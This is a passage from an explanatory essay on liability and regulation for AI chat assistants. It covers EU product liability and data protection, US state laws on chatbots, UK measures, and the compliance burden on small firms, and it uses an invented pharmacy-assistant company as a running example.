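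Courts have not yet settled whether wrong advice from a chat assistant counts as a product defect under the directive. The directive does not treat information as a product, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. But a chat assistant is software that produces information. A court might see the advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin as a defect in the software, or as merely a wrong statement, in which case the customer would have to rely on other law. The first view seems more natural, because the assistant is supposed to produce safe answers and the firm can test whether it does.

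The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. So the woman whose former partner saw her prescriptions would rely mostly on data protection law, which sets one of the shortest reporting deadlines. The company responsible for the data, here probably the pharmacy chain, generally has 72 hours to notify the authority of a breach that puts people at risk. The invented firm must tell the chain without undue delay, which is another reason to make the call the same day.

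### State laws in the US and the position in the UK

Some US states have laws that apply to the company that offers a product, whether or not it trained the model. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law exempts bots that only provide customer service, so it would not cover the invented assistant, but it could well cover a talking teddy bear such as Kumma.

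Another California law, AB 489, lets the state act against companies that develop or deploy AI whose wording falsely implies that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A firm that offers an AI pharmacy assistant to Californians should therefore not call it "your online pharmacist". In Utah, a company that breaks consumer protection law cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement.

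These laws are narrow, which makes them easier to follow. An engineer can write a test for the rule on suicidal thoughts in an afternoon. Broader laws have been less stable. Colorado passed one in 2024 with duties for both developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions about people, then postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. A team that sells across the country has to check each state's current text, which takes time even when the duties are light.

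The UK has focused on a few specific dangers. In July 2024 the government announced plans for duties on the developers of the most powerful models, which would exclude nearly all downstream teams. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, covered some modifiers directly through an offence involving AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. The offence depends on the purpose of the change, so it would apply even if the modifier used little computing power.

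For ordinary products, a British customer would rely mainly on existing consumer, data protection and negligence law. Parliament wrote the strict liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 with physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover software supplied without a physical object. If the Act does not cover such software, a customer with a bleeding ulcer may have to prove that the invented firm was careless, while a customer in France could rely on the new EU rules.

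### The burden on small firms

Rules tend to cost small companies more in proportion to their size. If preparing the documents for a high-risk system takes 60 working days, the invented firm, whose six employees work about 1,320 days a year between them, would spend 4.5% of its year's working time on the documents. A company with 600 employees would spend less than 0.05%. Williams and colleagues warn that such costs could keep start-ups out of the market and leave it to a few large companies. They add that some small firms might not comply if they thought they would never be caught.

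The EU has accepted part of this argument. In its amendment, it acknowledges that the burden was heavier than expected and reduces it in several ways. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which assessors must accept. They can also meet some quality management requirements in a simplified way, which only the very smallest companies could do before. And they get priority access to the EU-level sandbox, where companies can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision.

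Maximum fines are also lower for small companies. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A small company can be fined only up to the lower of the two. If the invented firm had a turnover of €1 million, its maximum fine would be €30,000, which would hurt the firm but probably not close it.

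Supporters of regulation can reply that duties may be proportionate without being weak. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer could add its changes to the upstream developer's documentation instead of writing its own from scratch. The amendment similarly lets small companies do less paperwork but still requires the same level of protection. This seems right, because a customer who bleeds after bad advice is harmed just as much when the advice comes from a small company.

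The number of employees is a poor guide to how much harm a company can do. The invented firm answers 20,000 messages a day, many from people who are ill, while a consultancy with 600 employees might use its own assistant only to book meeting rooms. A company's small size is a good reason to simplify its forms, lower its fees and give it free advice, but how much testing a product needs should depend on how many people use it and how badly it could hurt them.

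Simplified forms will not remove the cost of finding out whether the rules apply, which may be larger than the cost of filling in the forms. A six-person firm may need several hours with a specialist lawyer to find this out, while a large company has such lawyers on its staff. Published examples of products that are and are not high-risk, and of updates that do and do not count as substantial, would therefore help small firms more than another exemption. Schnurr recommends writing this guidance for engineers as much as for lawyers. It would help most if firms could also get quick answers from a regulator about cases the examples don't cover.
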